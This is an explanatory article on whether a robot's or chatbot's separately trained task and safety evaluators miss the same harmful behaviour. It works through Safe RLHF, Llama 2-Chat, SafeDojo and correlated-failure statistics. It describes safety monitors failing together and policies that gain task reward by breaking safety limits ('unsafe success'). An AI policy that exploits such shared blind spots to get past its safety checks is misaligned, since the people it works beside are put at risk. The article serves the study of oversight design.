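# Do Separately Trained Safety and Task Evaluators Fail Independently?

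## What are the task evaluator and the safety evaluator, and what counts as independent failure?

Methods for learning from human feedback train robots and other AI systems using people's judgements of behaviour instead of a hand-written objective. A robot's actions come from a policy, a learned program that turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. Engineers can rarely write a formula for a properly folded shirt, but most people can judge how well one is folded. So a person, called the instructor, assesses a sample of the robot's attempts. Engineers then train another program, called an evaluator, on those assessments and use it to score the many attempts that nobody has time to watch.

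Some systems have two evaluators. The task evaluator scores how well a behaviour accomplishes the task, and engineers call it a reward model when its score drives training. The safety evaluator judges whether a behaviour is dangerous, and they call it a cost model when training has to keep its score under a limit. Designers split the roles hoping that each evaluator will catch the other's mistakes. That works only if the two tend to fail in different cases, which separate training does not guarantee.

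Suppose a robot arm clears dishes from a table into a tub while a person sits beside it. One camera records every run, and one instructor watches the recordings and provides the feedback for both evaluators.

### From human judgements to two evaluators

Ratings are the simplest feedback. The instructor rates each run, and the evaluator learns to predict the rating from the recording and the instruction. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) used a scale on which 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal and 5 means it meets every requirement. In the paper's tests on a real robot arm, a person gave a reward of 1 for each success and 0 otherwise. Training on those rewards raised the arm's success rate from 5% to 75% at moving a toy monkey onto a towel, and from 10% to 90% at opening a drawer. When a learned evaluator gave the rewards instead, the success rates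 reached 50% and 80%. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

Comparisons require less of the instructor, who watches two runs and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each run a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that the instructor prefers run A to run B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the evaluator to make the instructor's actual choices as likely as possible. Comparisons suit failed attempts, for which "60% complete" may mean little but "worse than the other one" is clear. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a task evaluator partly to predict which of two recordings better completes the task, though they built the pairs automatically, for instance by ranking an expert demonstration above a failure.

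Safety costs can also be learned from comparisons, as in the work that *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reviews. However, adding 10 to every score leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. This doesn't matter for a task evaluator, which only has to rank runs. But a safety evaluator has to mark the point at which behaviour becomes too dangerous, and comparisons between runs don't determine that point. Someone has to supply it, for example by labelling some runs safe or unsafe.

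Interventions, in which the instructor takes over the controls, are harder to interpret. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats a takeover as a preference for the corrected behaviour over what the robot was doing. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used takeovers and a label for each run's outcome to train a program that estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which is a kind of task evaluator. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, instead used interventions to train a safety evaluator, a program that imitates a human overseer's decisions to step in during Atari games.

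The right reading depends on why the person stepped in. Our instructor may have feared for the diner's hand, or may have lost patience because the arm was taking too long with a spoon. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the operator steps in when the robot is unlikely to make meaningful progress, so a takeover doesn't necessarily mean danger. Preferences are ambiguous in the same way. According to *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), realistic preferences reflect an unknown mixture of objectives, but the usual methods for learning a reward and a cost together need a different kind of label for each.

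A cleaner approach is to ask about safety directly. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, cut each run into segments, and a person or an automatic checker marks a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe moment. Every moment in the segment then gets that label. If the arm brushes the diner's sleeve for one second of a five-second segment, the four harmless seconds are also labelled unsafe. The safety evaluator learns to classify a moment as unsafe when similar moments appear more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with sufficient feedback, the evaluator's errors are false alarms, so the learned cost overstates the true one.

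Their proof assumes the labels are correct. An instructor who misses a light contact labels a dangerous moment as safe, and such contacts are easy to miss in a recording. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge videos of simulated robot runs, and they warn that viewers may not notice brief contacts and small clearance violations.

### A limit in training, a veto in operation

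A policy trained only on the task score may act dangerously to finish faster. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks on which unconstrained training earned high rewards but broke the safety limits. The usual remedy is to maximise the expected total reward while keeping the expected total cost below a budget $d$.

In practice the trainer often rewards the policy with the task score minus $\eta$ times the cost. The weight $\eta$ rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls while it is below the budget. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot arms this way, with one program that scores success and another that predicts contact with obstacles. At our table, if an arm cleared quickly but kept swinging past the diner's face, its cost would add up and $\eta$ would rise until the penalty outweighed the task score gained by rushing.

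The budget limits the average cost across runs, and neither of the two standard methods that *Physical AI* compares guarantees that any single run is safe. The budget also covers only the cost that the safety evaluator assigns. If the safety evaluator misses a harmful behaviour, that behaviour adds too little to the cost, and the main remaining deterrent is a low score from the task evaluator.

The other use is to veto actions while the robot is working. In *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025), a learned risk estimator checks each small movement as the arm carries out a larger action. If the predicted risk passes a threshold, the system interrupts the action and hands control to a recovery policy, which serves only to get the robot out of danger. This estimator was trained on recorded violations, but one trained on an instructor's labels could do the same job, as in the Atari experiments.

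A veto of this kind does not use the task evaluator, which has already shaped the policy. Unless the designers also run the task evaluator during operation, the arm at the table has only one learned check, and the question of independent failure does not arise.

### Misses, joint misses and independence

Counting mistakes requires a cutoff. Suppose a task mark of 4 or 5 counts as approval, as does an estimated danger below 10%. An evaluator misses when it approves a harmful behaviour that it should have marked down.

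If the arm reaches behind a tall jug and knocks a glass into the diner's lap, both evaluators should mark the run down, because the spill harms the diner and the glass is not in the tub. A task mark of 5 would be a miss by the task evaluator, and a danger estimate of 3% would be a miss by the safety evaluator. If both happen on this run, it is a joint miss.

The two evaluators fail independently when their joint miss rate equals the product of their separate miss rates. Suppose that in 1,000 runs with a spill like this one, the task evaluator misses 100 and the safety evaluator misses 50. If they fail independently, about 5 runs get past both. But if the jug hid the glass from the camera in all 50 runs the safety evaluator missed, and the task evaluator missed those runs too, then 50 get past both. Each evaluator's miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing them separately would not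 reveal the difference.

Separate training, correlated scores and correlated errors are easy to confuse. Two evaluators are separately trained if they are separate programs, each fitted to its own labels. Their scores are correlated if runs that get a high score from one tend to get a high score from the other. Their errors are correlated if both are wrong on the same runs more often than chance would produce. Only the correlation between errors determines how much the second evaluator adds, and neither separate training nor correlated scores are a good guide to whether errors are correlated.

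Two safety checks can produce closely correlated scores and still disagree about which runs fail. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied fixed safety rules to simulated robot runs, and added a check on twisting loads to an existing check on contact force. The margins by which runs passed or failed the two checks had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.89. The pass-or-fail verdicts agreed much less, with a phi coefficient (a correlation for yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.31 to 0.49 across three policies. Only 4% to 6.5% of runs failed the new check, and a close match between margins on ordinary runs is weak evidence about which few will fail. Both checks were rules rather than learned evaluators, and the comparison does not show which verdicts were mistaken, so it cannot establish whether learned evaluators make mistakes independently.

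The opposite case is more worrying, because the evaluators can fail together even when their scores are negatively correlated. At our table, faster runs clear more dishes but pass closer to the diner, so the task score rises with speed and the safety score falls. A designer who saw this negative correlation over a thousand runs might conclude that the evaluators have little in common. But when the glass tips over behind the jug, the table still looks clear in the picture, so the task evaluator gives the run a 5. No contact is visible either, so the safety evaluator's danger estimate stays low. Both evaluators are wrong about the same scene, and the only way to find out is to compare their verdicts with what actually happened to the diner.

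### When the harm leaves the task done

Task and safety evaluators answer different questions, so they can disagree and both be right, unlike two line judges ruling on the same ball. *SafeDojo* notes that a run may make progress while causing unsafe contact, or avoid every collision and still fail the task. How often the two evaluators agree is therefore a poor measure of how reliable they are.

The task evaluator can catch a harm only if the harm also spoils the task. The spilled glass does, so both evaluators have a chance to reject that run. Suppose instead that the arm puts every dish in the tub but strikes the diner's wrist on the way. The table is clear, so the task evaluator is right to give full marks. Only the safety evaluator can then reject the run, so if it misses 5% of such blows, the pair also misses 5%. Independence cannot lower that rate, because the task evaluator has made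 no error.

Luo and colleagues call this outcome unsafe success. In one simulated scene, the robot has to move a coffee can that is holding up a bottle. When it does, the bottle falls, but the standard check still records a success. Across four policies and 97 tasks, about 71% of successful runs were unsafe. Luo and colleagues designed every task to have an unsafe shortcut, so the figure doesn't measure how common the problem is in ordinary work.

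Fan and colleagues provide more useful evidence on that point because they scored existing benchmark tasks. In 18,000 simulated episodes, 58% of failed runs broke a safety rule, compared with 22% of successful ones. Safety violations and task failures therefore tend to occur together, so a task score gives some information about safety. *SafeDojo* suggests that this happens because collisions can block the arm's path, loosen its grip and knock the target out of place.

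Most runs succeeded, however, and 3,324 of those successes were unsafe, roughly two thirds of all unsafe runs. This share also appears to be higher for more capable policies. When Fan and colleagues ran five policies on the same kitchen tasks, success ranged from 43% to 82%, while about half of each policy's runs were unsafe. The least successful policy finished the task in about 42% of its unsafe runs, and the most successful did so in 76%. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a more capable robot will complete the task in a larger share of its unsafe runs, leaving only the safety evaluator to flag them. The scenes contained no people, though, and the rules are proxies for harm (a 200-newton limit on contact force, for example), so the exact shares can't be assumed to hold for a robot arm working beside a diner.

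The line between the two kinds of hazard depends partly on what the instructor has to rate. On the scale that Lee and colleagues used, instructors rated only the final state, so a run could still score 5 despite a blow to the wrist along the way. If instructors marked down any run they would not want repeated, they would take points off for the blow, and the task evaluator could learn to penalize it too. But the task score would then partly measure safety, which the two-evaluator design was meant to avoid.

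## What do separately trained evaluators share in practice?

The most fully documented attempt to keep the two judgements apart involves chatbots rather than robots. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained one model to score how helpful a chatbot's answer is and another to score how harmful it is. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The helpfulness model acts as a task evaluator, and the harmfulness model acts as a safety evaluator. Dai and colleagues call the two models independent, but their description of the training shows how much the models had in common.

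### Two rankings of the same answers

Annotators first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech and financial crime. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any category. The annotators then ranked two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues put the two rankings into separate datasets, which contain the same questions and answers and differ only in their labels.

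The reward model $R$ learns from the helpfulness rankings. Let $x$ be the question, $y_w$ the answer that won the ranking and $y_l$ the answer that lost. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(y_w,x)-R(y_l,x)\big)\big],$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. This is the Bradley–Terry model again: the loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's.

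The cost model $C$ needs more than rankings, because comparisons cannot say where danger begins. In its dataset $y_w$ is the more harmful answer, and each answer also has a safety label $s$, which is $+1$ for harmful and $-1$ for harmless. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(C(y_w,x)-C(y_l,x)\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_wC(y_w,x)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_lC(y_l,x)\big)\big].$$

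The first term ranks the answers by harm but doesn't set a cutoff between harmful and harmless. The label terms set that cutoff at zero by pushing the costs of harmful answers above it and those of harmless answers below it. A harmless answer adds about 2.13 to the loss if its cost is 2, but only about 0.13 if its cost is −2.

Ideally, every answer the chatbot gives would have a cost of zero or less. Training can't easily enforce that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

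$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]\le d,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's parameters. (They write the limit as $-d$.) The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and −3 in the other two, so the later rounds required the average answer to be well inside the safe range. To enforce it, they solve

$$\min_\theta\max_{\eta\ge 0}\ \big[-\mathbb{E}[R(y,x)]+\eta\,(\mathbb{E}[C(y,x)]-d)\big].$$

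The penalty weight $\eta$ rises and falls as it does in *SafeDojo*.

Over the three rounds, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The project's own crowdworkers labeled those answers, as they had the training data. If they tended to overlook some kind of harm, it would be missing from both the training labels and the test. Dai and colleagues also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as a judge, and its comparisons of the chatbots were almost consistent with the human ones.

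### The same annotators and the same starting network

One data-labelling firm supplied the annotators. It began with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched the research team's answer key at least 90% of the time. The researchers then sampled at least 10% of each batch of labels and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the sample. These checks remove careless work, but they can't catch a mistake in the researchers' own standard, and such a mistake could enter both datasets.

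According to the appendix, both evaluators also started from LLaMA-7B, Meta's pretrained language model, with a new final layer that outputs a score. The chatbot started from Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA-7B with extra training on instructions, so all three models descend from one network. Even with separate training, both evaluators could miss the same problem because of the annotators or the base model, and later sections examine the evidence on each.

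Dai and colleagues have evidence that splitting the labels helped. Annotators' agreement rate was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. A single preference forces each annotator to decide how much helpfulness to give up for safety, and people are likely to decide that differently. Asking about each criterion separately removes this trade-off and makes the labels clearer.

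However, these figures measure how much annotators agree on the same question, whereas independence depends on whether two evaluators, asked different questions, misjudge the same response. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine and every annotator misses the error and ranks the response as helpful and harmless, agreement is perfect on both criteria and both evaluators learn the same mistake. Clearer labels should make each evaluator more accurate, but high agreement doesn't measure how much their errors overlap.

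The annotators may not have kept the criteria fully separate either. In early consultations, Dai and colleagues found that crowdworkers could have trouble understanding the artificially separated preferences, and wrote two guides to help them. If an annotator still let the tone of a refusal affect the helpfulness ranking, the reward model would have been trained partly on safety judgements.

### Why opposed goals don't guarantee separate errors

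Collecting different conversations for each evaluator looks like a stronger form of separation, but the same people may still produce both sets. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected separate conversations at the AI company Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For the helpfulness data, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke the chatbot into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers frequently invited workers on the upsetting harmlessness task to switch to the helpfulness task, so the two groups of workers could overlap.

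Models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, which shows that the two goals conflict in many of the test conversations. It doesn't prove that the two kinds of evaluator make different mistakes, because the test scored each model against labels for a quality it had not learned to judge. If a user asks for help planning a bank robbery, a helpfulness model that ranks a detailed plan above a refusal is judging helpfulness correctly and is wrong only by the harmlessness labels. The test didn't measure how often both models would approve a reply that is bad by both standards, such as confident instructions for wiring a lamp that leave its metal case live.

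The opposition also depends on the training data. Bai and colleagues found that a single model trained on both datasets could learn to favour both helpful replies and polite refusals of harmful requests. Meta kept two models for its 2023 chatbot, Llama 2-Chat, but mixed their data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of data from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and helpfulness data, which made up about a tenth of the mix.

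Adding helpfulness data to the safety model's training set improved its accuracy on pairs in which both answers were safe. Meta also started both evaluators from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same information as the chatbot. An evaluator without that information might reward invented facts. Designers who want independent evaluators may therefore have to accept lower accuracy in each one.

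After this training, the two models had learned much of the same ranking. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model picked the annotators' choice 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. Where annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, the figures were 94.3% and 89.9%, so the error rates were 5.7% and 10.1%. Both models would be wrong on about 0.6% of these pairs if their errors were independent, but on 5.7% if the helpfulness model failed on every pair the safety model got wrong.

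That difference matters because Meta used only one of the two scores to set each reward. It used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as possibly dangerous or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, the 0.15 threshold caught 55% of unsafe answers. If an unsafe answer to an untagged prompt scored 0.15 or higher for safety, its reward depended entirely on the helpfulness model.

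### A cost model that responds to keywords

Later work on the Safe RLHF cost model suggests one way such a miss could arise. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) found that the cost model responded more to alarming words than to meaning. When a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock and the chatbot suggested calling a locksmith, the cost model classed the answer as unsafe. It did the same to a refusal that called social engineering dangerous and unethical.

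Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones containing alarming words. A high score means the evaluator can tell the two kinds of request apart. The cost model scored 0.07 on one chatbot's answers and 0.32 on another's, while human judges scored 0.89 and 0.92.

The examples are mostly false alarms, which make a chatbot less useful but let no harm through. Pandit and colleagues warn that a harmful answer without the trigger words could also escape detection. In their main comparison, though, the cost model approved only 94 of 1,000 answers, and human experts judged 8 of those unsafe. Their replacement model approved 786 of the same answers, including 72 unsafe ones. It recognised far more of the safe answers but missed nine times as many unsafe ones. They did not test whether the reward model would have marked any of these answers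 down, so the keyword problem is a plausible but unmeasured cause of joint misses.

They also argue that ranking causes safe answers to be scored as unsafe. Five answers to one question yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, and in their worked example this imbalance raises a safe answer's cost to 0.1, just inside the unsafe range. The argument does not fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which attaches two label terms to every comparison. The example fixes the cost of an even safer answer at −0.9. With one label term for the first answer in each comparison, that answer's cost $C$ settles where $\sigma(C)=\sigma(-0.9-C)$, which gives $C=-0.45$, still in the safe range. The keyword results don't depend on this argument.

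### Two robot evaluators, one imagined future

A robot's evaluators receive camera images, which can leave out the part of the scene that matters, whereas a chatbot's evaluators receive the whole answer. *SafeDojo* adds another source of error because its policy practises inside a world model, a program that generates the video frames likely to follow from a planned movement. The world model generates eight steps at a time and bases each new prediction on the frames it has just generated.

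The task evaluator scores the generated frames for success. The safety evaluator receives the planned movement and the world model's compressed description of the scene before the movement, and estimates the chance of contact at each step. The task evaluator is an image classifier with 86.2 million parameters, while the safety evaluator is a different network with only 1 million. These evaluators are more separate than those in Safe RLHF, which started from the same network and received the same text.

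Both evaluators still depend on the world model. Suppose the arm at our table is practising this way, and the glass behind the jug disappears from the generated video after the first eight steps. The task evaluator then receives a picture of a tidy table, and the safety evaluator a scene description with no glass in it. *SafeDojo* acknowledges that prediction errors may accumulate and make both estimates less reliable over long runs.

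In an experiment on one simulated task, the choice of inputs affected how often the resulting policy finished the task without a collision. It did so in 48% of runs with the current scene and the planned movement as inputs, and in 36% with only predicted future states. The experiment did not measure how often both evaluators were wrong together. The accuracy tests also assessed each evaluator separately. The safety evaluator ranked moments of contact above moments without contact 91% to 97% of the time, and the task evaluator classified success correctly in 97% to nearly 100% of cases.

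The simulator recorded success and contact automatically, without an instructor, which rules out labelling mistakes by a person as a source of shared error. But its collision labels don't distinguish a light touch from a hard blow. For the real robot, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe runs, so the safety evaluator never learned from a real collision.

### One operator, several signals

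*UniIntervene++* notes that training on physical robots generally relies on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and make the correction. In *EvoHIL* (2026), the operator corrects unsafe actions and also confirms when the task is complete, and those confirmations update a success classifier. This keeps the classifier from treating its own predictions as proof of success, but the judgements of safety and task completion still share the operator as a source. In *PAKT* (2026), the operator steps in when behaviour is unsafe or merely poor, while a learned classifier grants the reward if its confidence exceeds 0.85.

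In *HiL-ResRL*, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026) give the operator an even larger role. The operator's labels are the final judgment of success. If the robot enters a dangerous state or gets stuck beyond correction, the operator triggers a failure signal and resets the robot. Both cases get the same label, so an engineer who later wanted to train a safety evaluator on these records would need another way to tell them apart.

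The operator also has a better view than the cameras. Liu and colleagues show a plug that appears to be in its socket in the base camera's image, although a person can tell that it is not fully inserted. The operator's label is therefore right where a classifier using that camera might be wrong. If both evaluators saw only the base camera's images, training them on the operator's correct labels would not give them the evidence they needed when the robot ran alone.

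Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, connect the two judgements more tightly. Their system treats each takeover as a preference for the operator's action over the robot's. To decide how much weight a correction deserves, it consults the task critic $Q$, a learned estimate of how likely an action is to lead to success. For a situation $s$, training pushes the weight $\beta$ toward

$$\beta_{\text{target}}=\sigma\big(Q(s,a_{\text{operator}})-Q(s,a_{\text{policy}})\big).$$

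If the critic scores the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. If it scores the policy's action higher by 2, the target falls to about 0.12. If the operator steers the arm away from the diner but the critic scores the shorter path past the diner's face higher, the correction has little influence because its weight comes from the task score.

This worked well when Mo and colleagues trained a robot to press a bell. The weight was highest near the bell, where an approach from the side could tip it over, and the robot succeeded in every test. With a fixed weight of 0.5, it succeeded in 76% of tests. A version that learned its weight from a constant target also succeeded every time, but took about 3.0 seconds per press instead of 2.4. However, tipping the bell over spoils the task, so the critic would be expected to rate the operator's correction higher. That would not be expected if the shortcut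 harmed someone but still rang the bell.

The table compares the inputs to the task and safety judgements in the five systems for which the most detail is available.

| System | Who labelled | Data | Starting network | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | Same annotators for both | Same questions and answers | LLaMA-7B for both | Same text |
| Llama 2-Chat, Meta | Human annotators; overlap not reported | Separate comparisons, then partly mixed | Chat model checkpoints for both | Prompt and answer for both |
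| *SafeDojo* | Simulator for both | Simulated runs for both; exact overlap not reported | Different networks, one world model | Task: generated frames. Safety: scene description and planned movement |
| HiL-ResRL, Liu and colleagues | Operator for both | Same live runs | No learned success classifier or safety evaluator | Operator's own view |
| OHP-RL, Mo and colleagues | Success classifier: not reported. Corrections: operator | Success classifier: not reported. Corrections: live runs | Pretrained image network for the success classifier; no safety evaluator | Policy: three cameras and force readings. Success classifier: not reported |

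### Robots with a separate source of safety information

None of the five systems is reported to use one group of people for task labels and another for safety labels. Some recent robot designs, though, add a check that doesn't rely on the operator's judgement. *SHaRe-RL* (2025) combines operator takeovers with a compliance layer, a part of the controller that limits how hard the robot can press. The limit holds even if the operator is looking elsewhere or pushing harder would raise the task score. But it covers only force, so it would not prevent accidents that take little force, such as the arm tipping a glass into someone's lap.

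Other designs add sensors. *SafeDojo*'s review of related work describes Safe-Night VLA and ThermoAct, two 2026 systems that add thermal sensing to colour cameras. A thermal sensor could distinguish a hot pan from a cold one that looks identical. However, both systems give the extra readings to the policy. To separate the evaluators' inputs, designers would have to give those readings to the safety evaluator but not to the task evaluator.

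AEGIS, a 2025 system that *SafeDojo* uses for comparison, is a filter that uses the geometry of the scene to block robot movements that would cross a safety boundary around an obstacle. It needs no safety labels from an operator. Across 16 simulated tasks, adding the filter raised the average share of collision-free runs from 64% to about 82%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 52% to 32%. Filters of this kind need precise geometry and well-calibrated cameras. If the camera's view of an obstacle is blocked, the filter and a task evaluator that uses the same camera may both fail on that scene.

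## How much protection is lost when errors coincide?

If a jug blocks the only camera, both evaluators can miss the same spill. The amount of protection lost depends on how often they miss the same runs. This applies only to harmful runs that both evaluators should mark down, which excludes the blow to the wrist.

### From separate miss rates to joint misses

Let $A$ be 1 on a run that the task evaluator misses and 0 on any other run, and define $B$ in the same way for the safety evaluator. The averages of $A$ and $B$ are the two miss rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$. The product $AB$ is 1 only when both evaluators miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, which gives

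$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Ap_B+\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If the evaluators fail independently, the covariance is zero. It is positive if their misses tend to fall on the same runs and negative if they tend to fall on different ones. Covariance also shrinks as misses become rarer, so statisticians usually rescale it to the correlation coefficient $\rho$, which never exceeds 1:

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_Ap_B+\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

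If each evaluator misses 5% of these harmful runs and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25%, or 25 runs in 10,000. A correlation of 0.3 between their errors adds $0.3\times0.0475$, which raises the joint rate to about 1.7%, or 168 runs. A single evaluator would miss 500, so adding the second still cuts misses by a factor of about three, compared with twenty if the errors were independent.

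A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for AI systems. In *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, Li (2026) studied language models that first classify network traffic and then identify the variant of an attack. The errors of the two stages had an average correlation of 0.298, although the correlation was close to zero on one dataset. The two stages answer different questions about the same input, much as a task evaluator and a safety evaluator do.

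Errors can overlap more when evaluators answer the same question. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested AI judges that decide whether to block an AI agent's proposed action, such as deleting a database. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors were independent, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43.

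Extra safeguards add no protection if their failures are perfectly correlated. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they were perfectly correlated.

A correlation well below 1 can also mean complete overlap. When two miss rates differ, the correlation can't reach 1, because the less accurate evaluator must miss some runs that the other catches. For $p_A\le p_B$, Yang gives the maximum as

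$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}}.$$

With miss rates of 5% and 10%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 spills, the maximum correlation between the evaluators' misses is about 0.69. At that value, the task evaluator misses every run that the safety evaluator misses. An engineer who read 0.69 as "partly correlated" would wrongly expect the task evaluator to catch some of those runs.

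### Why evaluators built apart still fail together

The formula shows how much protection a given correlation removes, but not what causes the correlation. Having two teams build the evaluators without any contact does not guarantee that their errors will be uncorrelated. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed this for systems in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and a majority vote decides the output.

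Their model considers the population of all programs that programmers might write for the job. A proportion $\theta(x)$ of these programs would fail on input $x$, and later authors call $\theta(x)$ the difficulty of the input. For evaluators, the population is all the evaluators that one training process might produce from different samples of runs and different random starting values, and $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of them that would miss the harm in situation $x$.

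Now draw two evaluators from this population at random, so that the choice of one has no effect on the choice of the other. In a given situation $x$, each misses with probability $\theta(x)$, and both miss with probability $\theta(x)^2$. The overall joint rate is the average of $\theta(x)^2$ across the situations that arise. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

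$$P(\text{both miss})=\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta),$$

where $p=\mathbb{E}[\theta]$ is the average miss rate. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation is equally difficult. In every other case the average pair does worse than independence predicts.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability $0.5(0.4)^2+0.5(0.6)^2=0.26$, slightly above the 0.25 that independence would give. The excess arises because the condition changes the odds for both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

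The robot example has a much larger gap between its easy and hard conditions. Suppose each evaluator misses 1% of harmful runs in ordinary scenes and 41% in scenes where something blocks the camera's view. Blocked views make up 10% of the harmful runs. The average miss rate is

$$0.9(0.01)+0.1(0.41)=0.05,$$

and the joint rate is

$$0.9(0.01)^2+0.1(0.41)^2=0.0169.$$

The pair therefore misses 1.69%, nearly seven times the 0.25% expected if their errors were independent. The variance of difficulty accounts for the other 1.44 percentage points, and the correlation between their errors is 0.30. The blocked scenes produce 99.5% of the joint misses.

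A miss by one evaluator is evidence that the run was difficult. In this example, a miss by the task evaluator raises the chance of a blocked view from 10% to 82%. The chance that the safety evaluator also misses then rises from 5% to about 34%. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, makes the same argument about two cooling pumps. If one fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too.

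The loss of protection depends on how much difficulty varies between situations, not on its average level. Two evaluators that each missed 41% of harm in every scene would fail independently, and together they would miss 16.8%. Evaluators that are nearly perfect in most situations can fail together far more often than independence predicts. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which no program ever fails on 99% of demands. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of all demands, and both programs in a randomly chosen pair fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the independent figure. Because the failures are concentrated in the remaining 1% of demands, a second program prevents only about a third of them.

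Adding more programs doesn't quickly solve the problem. In one case Eckhardt and Lee constructed, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the goal is a majority vote that fails less than once in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed under the assumed variation in difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty and chose a distribution they thought reasonable, so their numbers illustrate how large the effect could be but don't measure its actual size.

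### What the difficulty model leaves out

The joint rate depends on how often the hard situations arise. If the robot moved to a restaurant with taller jugs, and blocked views rose from 10% to 30% of harmful runs, each evaluator would miss 13% of harmful runs and both would miss about 5%, the same share that one evaluator alone missed before the move. A joint rate measured at one table therefore may not hold at another, even if the evaluators themselves haven't changed.

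The example also treats all blocked scenes as equally hard, but a jug may hide the whole spill in some scenes and only its edge in others. Suppose the spill is invisible in 41% of blocked scenes, where both evaluators always miss it, and both always catch it in the rest. Each evaluator still misses 41% of blocked scenes, but the joint miss rate rises from 1.69% to 4.1%. Littlewood and colleagues similarly split the covariance into a part between classes of situation and a part within each class. They expect the part within each class to be positive in most cases. When it is positive, multiplying miss rates class by class gives too low a joint rate, although the result is usually closer to the truth than the product of the overall rates.

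Real evaluators may do worse for another reason. The model assumes that the two training processes turn out independently in any given situation. If an instructor overlooks a harm and that mistake enters both sets of labels, the assumption fails, even if the harm is no harder to recognise than any other. For two stages that use the same model, Li splits their covariance into a part due to shared difficulty and an average of the covariance that remains at each level of difficulty.

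*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses the same separation for AI judges. It estimates a task's difficulty from how often the other models fail on it, then looks for pairs that fail together more often than that difficulty explains. Joint failures on easy tasks count most, because two judges that both fail where they should have succeeded are more likely to share a blind spot. At our table, a spill that both evaluators miss in plain view would be better evidence of a shared labelling mistake than one they both miss behind the jug.

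Finally, the formula describes the average pair that a training process would produce. Two particular evaluators may miss entirely different runs and so have no joint misses. Eckhardt and Lee point out that such a pair doesn't refute the model, just as two heads in two tosses don't show that a coin is biased. But a robot's owner has only one pair, and its rate of joint misses may be far above or below the average.

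### When the evaluators have different weaknesses

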